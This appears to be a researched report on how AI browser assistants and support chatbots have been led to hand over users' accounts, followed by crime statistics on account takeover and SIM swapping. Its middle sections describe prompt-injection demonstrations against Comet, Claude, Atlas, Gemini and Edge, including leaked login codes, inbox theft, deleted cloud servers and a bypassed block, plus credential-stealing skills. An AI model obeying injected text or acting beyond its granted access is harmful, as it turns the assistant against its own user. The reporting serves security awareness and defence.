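ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026) describes a victim who traced the charges to his assistant. Jason Weitzman, a former information security director in Martinez, California, said his bank, Chase, had flagged several gift purchases in euros, two of which went through for about $315. He searched his computer and found an add-on for Claude that, he said, told it to buy gift accounts with his stored payment details. Anthropic blamed a compromise of his device and refunded him after the station took up his case. Chase had rejected his claim, partly because the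 purchase came from an internet address it already associated with him. If Weitzman is right about the add-on, that would explain the address, because his own assistant was placing the orders and nobody needed to copy his session to another computer.

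## Can an assistant be misled into handing over accounts?

Jason Weitzman blamed an add-on for making his own assistant act against his interests. Researchers have caused similar failures in many demonstrations, and in several they gained control of the user's accounts at other companies. Recorded crimes are much rarer. The best-documented one, on Instagram in the spring of 2026, involved Meta's own assistant, which the victims may never have used.

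### How text on a page becomes an instruction

When a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a web page, the program combines its maker's rules, the user's request and the page's contents into one stream of text, and the language model responds to all of it together. Developers can mark where each part came from, and they train models to take instructions only from the user. But this training only gives the model a tendency, and nothing in the stream enforces it. Ordinary software often separates commands from data more strictly. A database program, for instance, can receive a command separately from the data it applies to, so a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains.

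Chalhoub, an expert quoted in Fortune (2025), said the main risk of an AI browser is that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". A model that ignored every instruction it reads would be much less useful, because people want assistants to answer emails and follow the directions on forms. An attacker can write text that looks like part of such a task.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Techlicious. The company had launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser built around its chatbot, two months earlier.

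In the summer of 2025, Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, did not separate the user's request from the text of the page. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user who was signed in to Gmail asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page. A stranger's comment on the page contained hidden instructions. With no further action from the user, Comet's assistant gave the stranger the user's email address and a new one-time code from the mailbox. Together these were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

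Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant. They reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later. Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. After publication, Brave found in further tests that such attacks were still possible and reported the problem again.

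Outsiders had little other evidence for judging Comet's safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, found that Perplexity had published research on limiting prompt injection but no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet itself. It also noted that Comet runs on its own once a user starts it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps.

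### The wall between websites

Since 1995, browsers have followed a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another site's pages. A dubious page open in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next. The rule also applies within a page, so an advertisement embedded in a webmail site cannot read the emails around it. An assistant that sees everything its user sees can carry information between sites despite this rule.

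Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how well seven AI browsers followed the rule. They built test websites and tried each assistant by hand in late January and early February 2026. Atlas appears twice in the table because its assistant had an ordinary mode and an Agent Mode that could act on pages.

| Assistant | Read content embedded from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed the page's instructions in a simple test |
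|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | no | with permission | with permission |
| Claude in Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Gemini in Chrome | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no |
| Brave Leo | no | no | no |
| Copilot in Edge | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |

In Atlas's Agent Mode, the researchers got a page to steal content from a site embedded in it, and an embedded site to steal content from the page around it. The second result is more worrying because many ordinary pages embed third-party advertisements. The researchers found the conditions for the same theft in Claude, Gemini and Comet, but no working attack, because the models refused their simple attempts.

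OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection, which is a fair description of the study's limits. In the simple test, the user told the assistant to do whatever the page said, so the test did not show that a stranger's page could take over without the user's help. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner had deliberately left writing clever injections to others. They wanted to know what would protect the user once an injection worked, and in the first, third, fourth and fifth rows of the table, only the model's own resistance did.

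Claude had the widest powers. It runs as an extension with permission to read every site, and the researchers found it could run code inside a page, which none of the other assistants did. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it could read a password the user had typed, even though the screen showed only dots. Anthropic blocks it completely from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

Some assistants also mixed up what they had read on different sites. The researchers' test pages mentioned animals that an invented person, Alice, liked. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list those animals from pages it had visited earlier. The researchers worry that, even without a hidden instruction, an assistant could store a false phone number from a fake bank page and later give it to a user who asks how to call her bank.

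The assistants with the fewest powers did best. But Edge's Copilot could freely read the user's other open tabs, so the "no" in its first column does not mean it kept all sites separate. Microsoft, which makes Edge, funded part of the study through gifts.

The University of Washington, where both researchers work, says that Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings, Perplexity and OpenAI declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Kohlbrenner said that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

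Two other groups have studied the same weakness. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security research firm Trail of Bits, reports working attacks but names no products because the affected companies declined to coordinate on disclosure. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that earlier prompt injection attacks mostly targeted single pages, and describes a benchmark that tests whether planted text can make an AI browser carry information from one site to another.

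### When reading the mailbox is enough

Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, supplied the injections that the university study had left out, presenting them in August 2026 at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. In its own statement, Zenity (2026) says the attacks reached every major AI browser it tested, and that some ended in account takeover or remote control of the victim's computer. Zenity also uses the statement to announce $125 million in new funding and invite readers to book a product demonstration. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) lists the five browsers as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge.

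The Claude demonstration most closely resembles the audit of invented accounts, in which access to email alone put three other accounts at risk. A user asked Claude to summarize her latest emails, and the attacker had written one of them. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026), the attacker could then copy her inbox, gain access to every file in her Google Drive, and take over her Slack and X accounts. Slack and X sent their codes to her mailbox, as they would for the real owner. A second factor kept outside the mailbox, such as a passkey, would probably have stopped both takeovers.

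Claude has a mode that asks the user before it acts, but Notebookcheck reports that the attack worked in that mode too. *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks*, a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team (ThaiCERT) of an earlier Zenity analysis, says this safeguard depends largely on policy and that users may get into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

On Comet, the attacker got in through a calendar invitation. The assistant could use the victim's unlocked password manager, the 1Password extension, and the attacker got all the saved passwords while the owner was locked out. This is closest to the bottom row of the audit, where an intruder with email, texts and login codes could reach nine of the ten accounts. Zenity says 1Password traced the cause to the way Comet runs its assistant and found no fault in its own software.

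Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. In a second test, it filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from placing the order itself, but they covered only what it could click, not what it could ask another assistant to do. Amazon's shopping assistant placed the order when Atlas asked, and charged the victim's card.

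The Gemini and Edge results mostly involved damage. Both browsers had a block on access to programs on the user's own computer, but Zenity got past it. Gemini then deleted live servers in the victim's cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database.

The company that ran these demonstrations profits when businesses fear such attacks, and it gave no success rate in its statement. An attack that works once on stage may fail against most real targets. Still, Brave and the university independently found related weaknesses, and the companies did not dispute in their published replies that the attacks worked.

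### What the companies fixed

Perplexity has the clearest record of repairs. Zenity reported the Comet flaws to the company on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity stopped the assistant from opening files on the user's computer. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* (2026) reports that Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that the attacks no longer worked. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity bypassed the file block twice but gives no dates, so the February check may have come after both bypasses.

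Anthropic received Zenity's reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label companies commonly give to reports they do not plan to treat as flaws. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. SecurityWeek found that both sets of problems were still unpatched when Zenity published its details in August.

Zenity says that some companies patched quickly and others regarded the behavior as intended, but it does not say which companies took which view. Anthropic's label is the closest any named company has come on record to taking the second position. That position has some logic, because customers want these products to read pages and act in signed-in accounts. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury agrees that the problem is difficult and told reporters that "this is not a bug we can patch away", though Zenity sells outside protection and so benefits from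 that conclusion.

OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (2026) gives 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working and 9 July as the planned announcement date, about a month before Zenity's talk. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a product reshuffle. OpenAI moved the assistant's browsing functions to ChatGPT's desktop app, which supports logging in to accounts, and offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. Zenity's Atlas results do not show how well these replacements resist the same attacks.

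Anthropic, by contrast, took Claude in Chrome out of testing in late August 2026 and made it available on all paid plans, with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). It is unclear whether those defences stop the attack that Zenity showed three weeks earlier.

### Attacks on strangers

Zenity also found a real campaign that used AI assistants to collect credentials. Criminals copied legitimate "skills", which are add-on instructions for particular jobs, and offered the copies in a public registry run by the software company Vercel. The copies behaved normally until they had gained a good reputation. Then the criminals added instructions to search software developers' computers for login keys and cloud credentials and send them out.

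Vercel and GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed the listings within hours of Zenity's report. These skills had been installed more than a million times in total, but that is not a count of victims, and Zenity does not say how many credentials the criminals obtained. The criminals were after developers' keys, and Zenity reports no takeover of anyone's personal mail or bank account.

### The Instagram takeovers

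The Instagram case had thousands of likely victims, and the attackers did not need to hide any text. In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts, promising to make recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Users could ask it to email a password reset link. The system should have sent the link only to the address on file for the account, but it also sent links to addresses that strangers supplied.

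Meta reported the failure to state attorneys general. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska on 5 June, says the company discovered the problem on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach from 17 April, which gives the attackers just over six weeks before Meta discovered it. They may have had longer, because people on Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March, according to a report by the news site 404 Media that Engadget cites.

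The Maine entry lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them Maine residents. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no second factor, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the first report of the filing, instead reported "at least" 20,225 people.

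The Maine entry does not show whether the total of 20,225 covers only the United States. Meta's letters list 30 affected people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 3.4 million residents. If the rate were the same across the country, the US total would be about 7,000, so the reported total probably includes people in other countries.

Attackers took over several prominent accounts at about the same time. One was the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, which posted an AI-generated political image. Reports also named the beauty retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the White House hack but didn't say how it happened, so the link to the support assistant is inferred from the timing and from what security researchers saw on Telegram.

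Intruders could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and seen which other services the owner had connected. Meta says it does not know what, if anything, they looked at.

### What the second factor stopped

Attackers aimed password resets at accounts with a second factor but did not take over those accounts, according to a correction Engadget made to its article on 10 June. Early reports had said that attackers could reset passwords even on these accounts, which made the second factor sound useless.

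Meta's letter supports the correction. It says that an intruder who had reset the password could log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. So a second factor stopped the login, but it did not stop the system from sending the reset link to a stranger or, apparently, the stranger from choosing a new password. An owner with a second factor may therefore have found that her old password no longer worked, even though nobody had entered her account.

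The evidence of how well second factors worked comes from Meta's description of the login and from reports by researchers who watched the attackers. Neither source includes the number of protected accounts that received a reset. The figure of 20,225 doesn't show how well second factors worked, because Meta excluded protected accounts from the count from the start.

The protection worked because Meta's assistant had no access to the second factor. In Brave's demonstration, the one-time code arrived in a mailbox that the hijacked assistant could read.

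### Whose mistake was it?

Meta says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames a bug in a separate piece of code that should have compared the two email addresses. By Meta's explanation, nobody misled the language model. It passed on a request, and ordinary software wrongly approved it. A plain web form with the same bug would have sent out the same links.

Critics blame the assistant's role, arguing that a chatbot open to anyone should not have the power to decide who owns an account. This Week in Security describes hackers who repeatedly tricked the chatbot and says they got it to send a code to the wrong address "simply by asking". Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April* found the number of victims less striking than how long the flaw stayed open.

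The two explanations are compatible. Meta concedes in its letter that its system sent reset links to addresses with no connection to the accounts. According to Engadget, the assistant also seems to have relied on the requester's apparent location, which is easy to fake. With so few other safeguards, one missing address check was enough to hand over an account, and the critics are right that this was a design choice. Meta is probably right that the check belonged in ordinary code, because a model that refuses most suspicious requests would still let some through. Only Meta's logs could show how much of each decision the model made.

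Meta's repairs fit its own explanation better. On the day it discovered the abuse, it switched off the tool and cancelled every outstanding link the faulty path had produced. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It plans to fix the email comparison before bringing the tool back, and it is reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It has not said that it will stop the assistant from handling password resets.

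Unlike the victim in the AI browser demonstrations, the Instagram victims had not chosen an assistant or given it access to their accounts. Meta's assistant gave strangers access to thousands of people's accounts, much as Apple's telephone staff gave a stranger a temporary password for Mat Honan's account in 2012.

In the reachable-accounts model, an Instagram account without a second factor required no real proof during those weeks, so anyone could open it. Turning on a second factor beforehand would have kept the intruder out, but disconnecting every assistant from the owner's mail would not have.

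## How does control of accounts become fraud, extortion or impersonation?

Meta does not know what, if anything, the Instagram intruders looked at. Better evidence of what criminals do inside an account comes from Google, which could trace intruders' steps in Gmail, and from victims who reported their losses. Neither source covers AI assistants specifically, but a criminal who reached a mailbox through an assistant would probably want much the same things as other intruders.

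### What intruders did inside Gmail

Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014), in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, analysed break-ins to Google accounts between 2011 and 2014 in which a person worked through each account by hand. These were rare, at about nine a day per million active users. When the researchers entered 200 fake logins into phishing pages, someone tried a fifth of them within half an hour.

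Intruders spent three minutes on average deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, and left it alone if it wasn't. If it looked promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes going through the mail. They usually searched the mailbox, and more than half of their searches used words about banks and money transfers. About 2% used words for passwords and other accounts, and about 1% used words for photos, videos, passports and similar material.

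Account takeover seems to have been an office job for some intruders. Five whom Google observed briefly started at about the same hour each day, took lunch at the same time and did little at weekends.

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) examined 159 hijacked work accounts at 111 organisations. In 78% of them, the intruder used email but none of the company's other online applications. In about a third, the pattern of access suggested that one group had broken in and sold the login to another.

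### How the FBI sorts complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the most detailed public count of recent crime. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received just over a million in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Five of the report's categories relate to stolen accounts. The average losses probably include many people who lost nothing.

| Heading | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss | What it covers |
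|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | about 4,700 | $359.7 million | about $76,500 | Break-ins to bank, payroll and health savings accounts |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | $185.8 million | about $5,900 | Fraudulent use of someone's personal information |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122.5 million | about $1,400 | Money or property obtained through threats |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | about $19,500 | Personal data leaked, or copied or used without permission |
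| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 | Payments diverted through compromised email or other messages |

The definition of account takeover used here comes from the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), a public warning, and leaves out mailboxes, social networks and chatbot accounts. This is a big omission because the Identity Theft Resource Center (2025), a US nonprofit that helps victims, found in a survey of the general public that the most common misuse was the takeover of a social media account, which 35.3% of victims reported.

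The two FBI counts of account takeover also disagree. By 25 November 2025, the FBI had received more than 5,100 complaints since January, with losses above $262 million. The annual report gives fewer complaints for the whole year but almost $100 million more in losses. The FBI says its figures can change as analysts review complaints, but it does not explain this difference. The warning asks victims to write "Account Takeover" in their complaint, so the count may depend partly on how people described what happened.

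The FBI also doesn't list account takeover as a crime type. It assigns each complaint exactly one type, so the 4,700 must also appear under other headings, and adding up the table would count some people twice.

The same rule hides chains of crimes, such as the one in which a stranger used a woman's mailbox to order from her store account and ask her brother for a loan. The FBI might file her complaint under credit card fraud, identity theft or personal data breach, but only one of them. Her brother's might go under confidence and romance fraud, which includes people deceived by a supposed relative. The totals would not link either complaint to the mailbox. The FBI's label for AI would not help, because it covers all 22,364 complaints that mention AI.

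Many victims never file a complaint, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scams cost US adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission. That ratio may not hold for hijacked accounts, since people who lose access to a bank account have a strong reason to tell someone.

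### Fraud

To take money from a bank account, a thief has to get past the login and any additional check on the payment. In the cases the FBI warns about, criminals pose as bank staff or copy the bank's website, and the owner gives them the password and the one-time code, so the code fails to keep them out. They then send the money to accounts they control, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets, and usually lock the owner out. The FBI mentions no case in which an AI assistant gave away a code.

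One takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks, according to the FBI. The victim's bank then has to try to recover the money from many accounts before the recipients move it on. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 incidents and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. That rate covers every kind of fraud, and the FBI gives no separate rate for account takeover. It also covers only the cases the team took on, so an ordinary victim's chances may be worse. The FBI tells victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately.

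Banks also stop some thefts before any money moves. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026) covers 6,188 people who contacted the center between April 2025 and March 2026. It recorded 317 failed attempts at misuse, and in two-thirds of them the company that issued the account alerted the customer. We can't tell from this what share of attempts banks catch, because few people call a helpline about a fraud their bank has already blocked.

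Smaller frauds, like the gift subscriptions bought through cyborghound's Claude account, need much less access. The FBI's definition of account takeover would not include them.

### Extortion

A hijacker can demand money to return an account or to keep its contents private. Bursztein and colleagues saw some intruders hold accounts for ransom. Others searched for sexual pictures and similar material, apparently to sell or use for blackmail, but the researchers couldn't tell from their data whether any blackmail followed.

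The FBI's 89,129 extortion complaints are weak evidence that account takeover leads to extortion, because most of them probably did not begin with a hijacked account. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Usually the victim has met someone online and sent the pictures, believing that the other person is the same age or wants a relationship. Sometimes the first message is a threat from a stranger who claims to have pictures. The FBI does not say how many of these submissions it filed as extortion, but if it filed them all that way, they would make up about 84% of the extortion complaints.

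Extortion complaints rose by about 3% from 2024 to 2025, while reported losses fell from $143.2 million to $122.5 million. Reported losses leave out much of the harm, because extortionists may still publish a victim's images if the victim refuses to pay.

If an intruder locks or empties an account, the company that runs it can often undo the damage. In October 2011, intruders who changed a Gmail password also deleted the owner's mail in 46% of cases. Google then let owners restore deleted mail, and by November 2012 the share had fallen to 1.6%. Bursztein and colleagues think the intruders deleted mail to stop owners from warning their contacts, but an owner who can restore mail would also have less reason to pay a ransom.

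Google can't get back private material that someone has already copied. The victim's best protection then is probably help from other people, but the FBI finds that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for it.

### Impersonation

An intruder who can send mail from a victim's account can easily impersonate her to her friends, because he already has her address and contacts. Bursztein and colleagues examined 200 messages that recipients had reported, all sent from hijacked accounts. About 65% asked for money, often with a story that the owner had been robbed while travelling, and 35% tried to steal the recipient's login. Over the next 60 days, intruders hijacked accounts on the victims' contact lists at 36 times the rate of randomly chosen active accounts. Friends often share a school or an employer, which may explain part of that difference.

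Even a quick scam of this kind took a day or two, because a friend had to reply and then receive the payment details. In a sample of 5,000 owners who got their accounts back, half did so in less than 13 hours. Quick recovery therefore ruined some scams, and intruders responded by locking owners out or continuing the conversation from a look-alike address. Phoning the owner before paying protects friends against both tactics.

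Scam messages about business payments can cost victims far more. In March 2025 an older buyer in Missouri received an email, supposedly from the company handling a property purchase, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI contacted the banks, which froze the money. The FBI classes such cases as business email compromise and does not say how many involved a hijacked mailbox.

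Criminals also impersonate people to lenders, which depends more on having a date of birth and Social Security number (the number that identifies a person to the US government and to lenders) than on controlling an account. But someone who controls the victim's email or phone account can intercept the alert that would have warned the victim. The Identity Theft Resource Center found 158 people who had suffered both a takeover and new accounts in their name. New accounts made up 38% of the misuse cases it recorded, and a third of them were credit cards. The center considers a credit freeze, which blocks new credit until the owner lifts it, the strongest protection. Identity theft complaints to the FBI rose 48% from 2024 to 2025, while losses rose about 7%.

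The center's figures give some support to the idea that one takeover leads to others. Among people who reported a single incident, 18% had suffered an account takeover. The share was 51% for two incidents, 68% for three and 80% for four or more. Some of this rise is expected, because a person with more incidents has more chances of having had a takeover. But if each incident carried an independent 18% chance of being a takeover, the shares would be only about 33%, 45% and 55% for two, three and four incidents. Email accounts made up 16% of the takeovers among people with several incidents, against 9% among people with one, which is consistent with attackers using a mailbox to reset other passwords. The figures do not show which incident came first.

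Sometimes the thief wants the account's name, as in Mat Honan's case, and thieves can resell short names like his. The FBI has no category for this trade, and the owner may struggle to estimate the loss.

### What victims report

Victims can spend more than a working week trying to recover from identity theft. *Shame and sleepless nights haunt scam victims* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an Identity Theft Resource Center survey, run in August and September 2026, that included 197 victims who had contacted the center. Among the identity theft victims in that group, 64% had spent more than 40 hours trying to sort out the crime, and most said their cases were still unresolved.

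Financial problems seem to make a case harder to resolve. In an Identity Theft Resource Center survey of 147 people, 55% reported a continuing financial problem, such as debt or unpaid bills, and 36% said they had gone without necessities. Of those with no financial problem, 53% said the matter was resolved, compared with 9% of those with at least one and none of those with three or more. Unresolved cases may also prolong financial problems, since a disputed debt keeps causing trouble until someone settles it.

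People whose accounts had been taken over reported an average of seven emotional reactions from the survey's list, compared with six for all victims. Frustration, anxiety, worry and anger were the most common reactions among all victims, each affecting at least 70%. About 10% of all respondents had thought about suicide because of the crime.

Other surveys give very different figures for thoughts of self-harm. In 2025 the Identity Theft Resource Center asked victims whether they had seriously considered self-harm. Of those who had contacted the center, 14.4% said yes, compared with 67.8% of the victims it found among the general public. The center thinks people who never seek help suffer more because they face the crime alone. Careless answers to an online questionnaire could also have inflated the higher figure. The lower figure is uncertain too, because only 4% of the people the center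 emailed replied, at most about 165 people. Serious distress is clearly common among people who ask for help, but these surveys can't show how common it is among all victims.

### What an assistant's memory could add

No published case appears to show a criminal using an assistant's memory, chat history or knowledge of the owner's writing to commit one of these crimes against the owner. Any effect is therefore an inference, and the Gmail study is the nearest evidence.

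An AI assistant probably adds little to the risk of fraud. The intruders that Bursztein and colleagues studied wanted financial information, which a mailbox usually contains, and an assistant's stored memory can't approve a payment that needs a passkey. An assistant could shorten the 15 to 20 minutes an intruder spends reading, which might make less valuable accounts worth his time. The study describes a trade-off between how many accounts criminals attack and how thoroughly they exploit each one, and faster reading would ease it. But a criminal who has copied the mail can use his own language model, so he saves this time whether or not the victim has an assistant.

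Chat history could matter more for extortion. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and legal trouble that they may never have mentioned in an email. The two Chrome extensions that secretly copied chatbot conversations in 2025 would have collected this kind of material, though nobody seems to have reported blackmail as a result. Extortionists have so far relied instead on pictures that victims sent them or claims they couldn't back up. Owners can reduce the risk by deleting old conversations before anyone copies them.

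Impersonation falls somewhere in between. In the Gmail study, intruders usually sent a few messages to many people at once. They wrote to fewer than ten people in only 6% of cases, and those messages tended to be more personal. The researchers suspected that personal messages took longer to write and that only some groups thought them worth the effort. An assistant that has information about the owner's brother and how she writes to him could save time and remove the odd phrasing that might make him suspicious. A thief who can read her sent mail already has the same information. A phone call to her would still expose the fraud, however well the message imitated her.

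Someone the owner knows might gain more from an assistant's memory than a stranger would. About 13% of the people who contacted the Identity Theft Resource Center could identify the thief, most often as a former spouse or partner. In 65% of the former-partner cases where the center knew how the information had got out, the partner had used one of the victim's devices without permission. A stranger looking for money can ignore most of a chat history, but a former partner may want to know where the victim goes and whom she confides in, and a memory file could contain both. To protect herself, she would have to sign the assistant out on every device he can reach, as well as change her bank password.

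## What does the record of SIM swapping show?

AI assistants are too new to show what usually happens when someone else gains control of a second factor, but phone numbers have a much longer record. News outlets in India and South Africa were warning about SIM swaps in 2008, and the record since then includes victim counts, an experiment on phone companies, court cases and new rules.

A phone company keeps a record of which SIM card goes with which number, and its staff update that record when a customer replaces a lost phone. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the staff to link the victim's number to the criminal's own SIM card. In a variant called port-out fraud, the criminal moves the number to a different phone company.

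### Complaints in the United States

Complaints to the FBI about SIM swapping peaked in 2022. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the bureau's earlier publications.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,611 | more than $68 million | about $42,000 |
| 2022 | 2,026 | $72,652,571 | about $35,900 |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48,798,103 | about $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $25,983,946 | about $26,500 |
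| 2025 | 971 | $17,366,758 | about $17,900 |

Complaints roughly halved between 2022 and 2025, and losses fell by 76%. From 2018 to 2020, the bureau received only 320 complaints in total, with losses of about $12 million.

That early total is too low. Michael Terpin, a cryptocurrency investor, lost about $24 million to a SIM swap in January 2018, and a T-Mobile customer lost about $38 million in 2020. Each loss was larger than the bureau's total for the whole period. The victims may not have filed a complaint, or analysts may have put their cases under another heading. The later totals could have similar gaps, and counting or missing a few thefts this large would change the average considerably.

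People who gave their age as under 60 filed 633 of the 971 SIM swapping complaints for 2025 and lost an average of about $11,100. The other 338 complainants, who were 60 or older or gave no age, lost an average of about $30,500. Only 14 of the 971 complaints mentioned AI, although victims would rarely know whether a criminal had used it.

### Why the British count rose

Recorded SIM swaps in the UK rose between 2023 and 2024. Cifas, a nonprofit fraud prevention service, runs a national database in which banks, retailers, insurers and phone companies record cases. Its *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) reports nearly 3,000 cases in 2024. Which?, a UK consumer organisation, gives the 2023 figure as 289. A rise from 289 to 3,000 would be about 940%, not 1,055%, so at least one of the published numbers is slightly off.

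Which? later reported 3,645 cases for 2024 and 5,058 for 2025, again from Cifas. The 2024 figure may be higher than the earlier one because members filed some cases late. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that cases rose 402% in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, but doesn't give the number of cases. If the 2025 cases were spread evenly over the year, there would have been about 12,700 in the first half of 2026, but the number could be much lower if most of the 2025 cases came after June.

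Cifas and FBI counts of SIM swaps are not comparable, because Cifas members can file a case whether or not the victim complains, while the FBI depends on victims to find its website and describe what happened. Cifas recorded five times as many swaps in 2025 as the FBI, although the UK has about a fifth of the US population. That is about 25 times as many per person, which surely overstates how much more likely Britons are to lose their numbers.

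The opposite trends are harder to dismiss. Part of the elevenfold rise in the Cifas count in 2024 may have come from more members filing cases or starting to use the category. But reports from victims rose too. Which?'s *Sim-swap fraud* found that those made to Action Fraud had doubled in a year. So the crime probably grew in the UK, though more slowly than the Cifas percentage.

Cifas attributes the 2025 increase to stolen personal data and increasingly automated attacks. Cavaglieri blames weak security checks at the mobile networks in *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*. Criminals in the US have just as much access to stolen data and automation, so those can't explain why complaints fell there, but better checks at US phone companies might.

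T-Mobile, one of the three biggest US carriers, says successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. The company credits identity checks and settings that let customers block changes to their SIM or number. It has also given nearly all its employees hardware keys for logging in, and reports a similar fall in stolen employee logins.

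The figures come from T-Mobile's internal data and start in 2022, the worst year in the national series. National complaints only halved over roughly the same period. Both numbers can be right if most of the remaining victims use other carriers, but nobody outside T-Mobile can check.

The bigger British banks offer some protection. According to Which?, they check with the phone networks whether a SIM has recently changed before they text anything sensitive, while many other payment providers don't. A third of British SIM-swap victims are 61 or older.

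### The Princeton test

The best evidence of how easily phone companies once transferred customers' numbers to strangers comes from a Princeton University study, *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). The researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US companies, and used each number for at least a week to build up a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. They followed a script, playing a stranger who knew little more than the customer's name and number.

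Of the 50 requests, 39 succeeded. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon approved all ten each, Tracfone approved six and US Mobile three.

At the three big companies, the callers passed the identity check by answering a question about recent calls or the latest payment. The researchers showed that an outsider could learn or influence both. One right answer was enough, even after several wrong ones. In the nine successful calls to Tracfone and US Mobile, staff made the SIM change without verifying the caller, and their computer systems allowed it. Some employees also disclosed parts of a customer's address or hinted at the right answer.

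Lee and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because real criminals often know more about their victims and put more pressure on staff. But the result applies to prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US mobile connections at the time. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of the three big companies and saw hints of stronger checks, but three accounts are too few to support a conclusion. A grant from a research programme run by Ripple, a cryptocurrency company, paid for the work.

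They then examined 145 websites that offered texted codes. At 17 of them, control of the phone number was enough to take over an account, because the site accepted a texted code both at login and for a password reset. Thirteen of the 17 recommended that arrangement or made it the default.

Some of this has changed. In January 2020 T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. In September 2019 none of the five companies could offer extra protection for prepaid accounts when the researchers asked. T-Mobile now offers locks on SIM changes and number transfers. But some websites in Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests still let in someone who could read only the owner's texts, even with a second factor turned on. The earlier study used a different sample, so the two don't show a trend.

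### What three cases cost

In the most public case, on 9 January 2024, someone used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator, to announce falsely that the agency had approved investment funds holding bitcoin. The price of a bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post.

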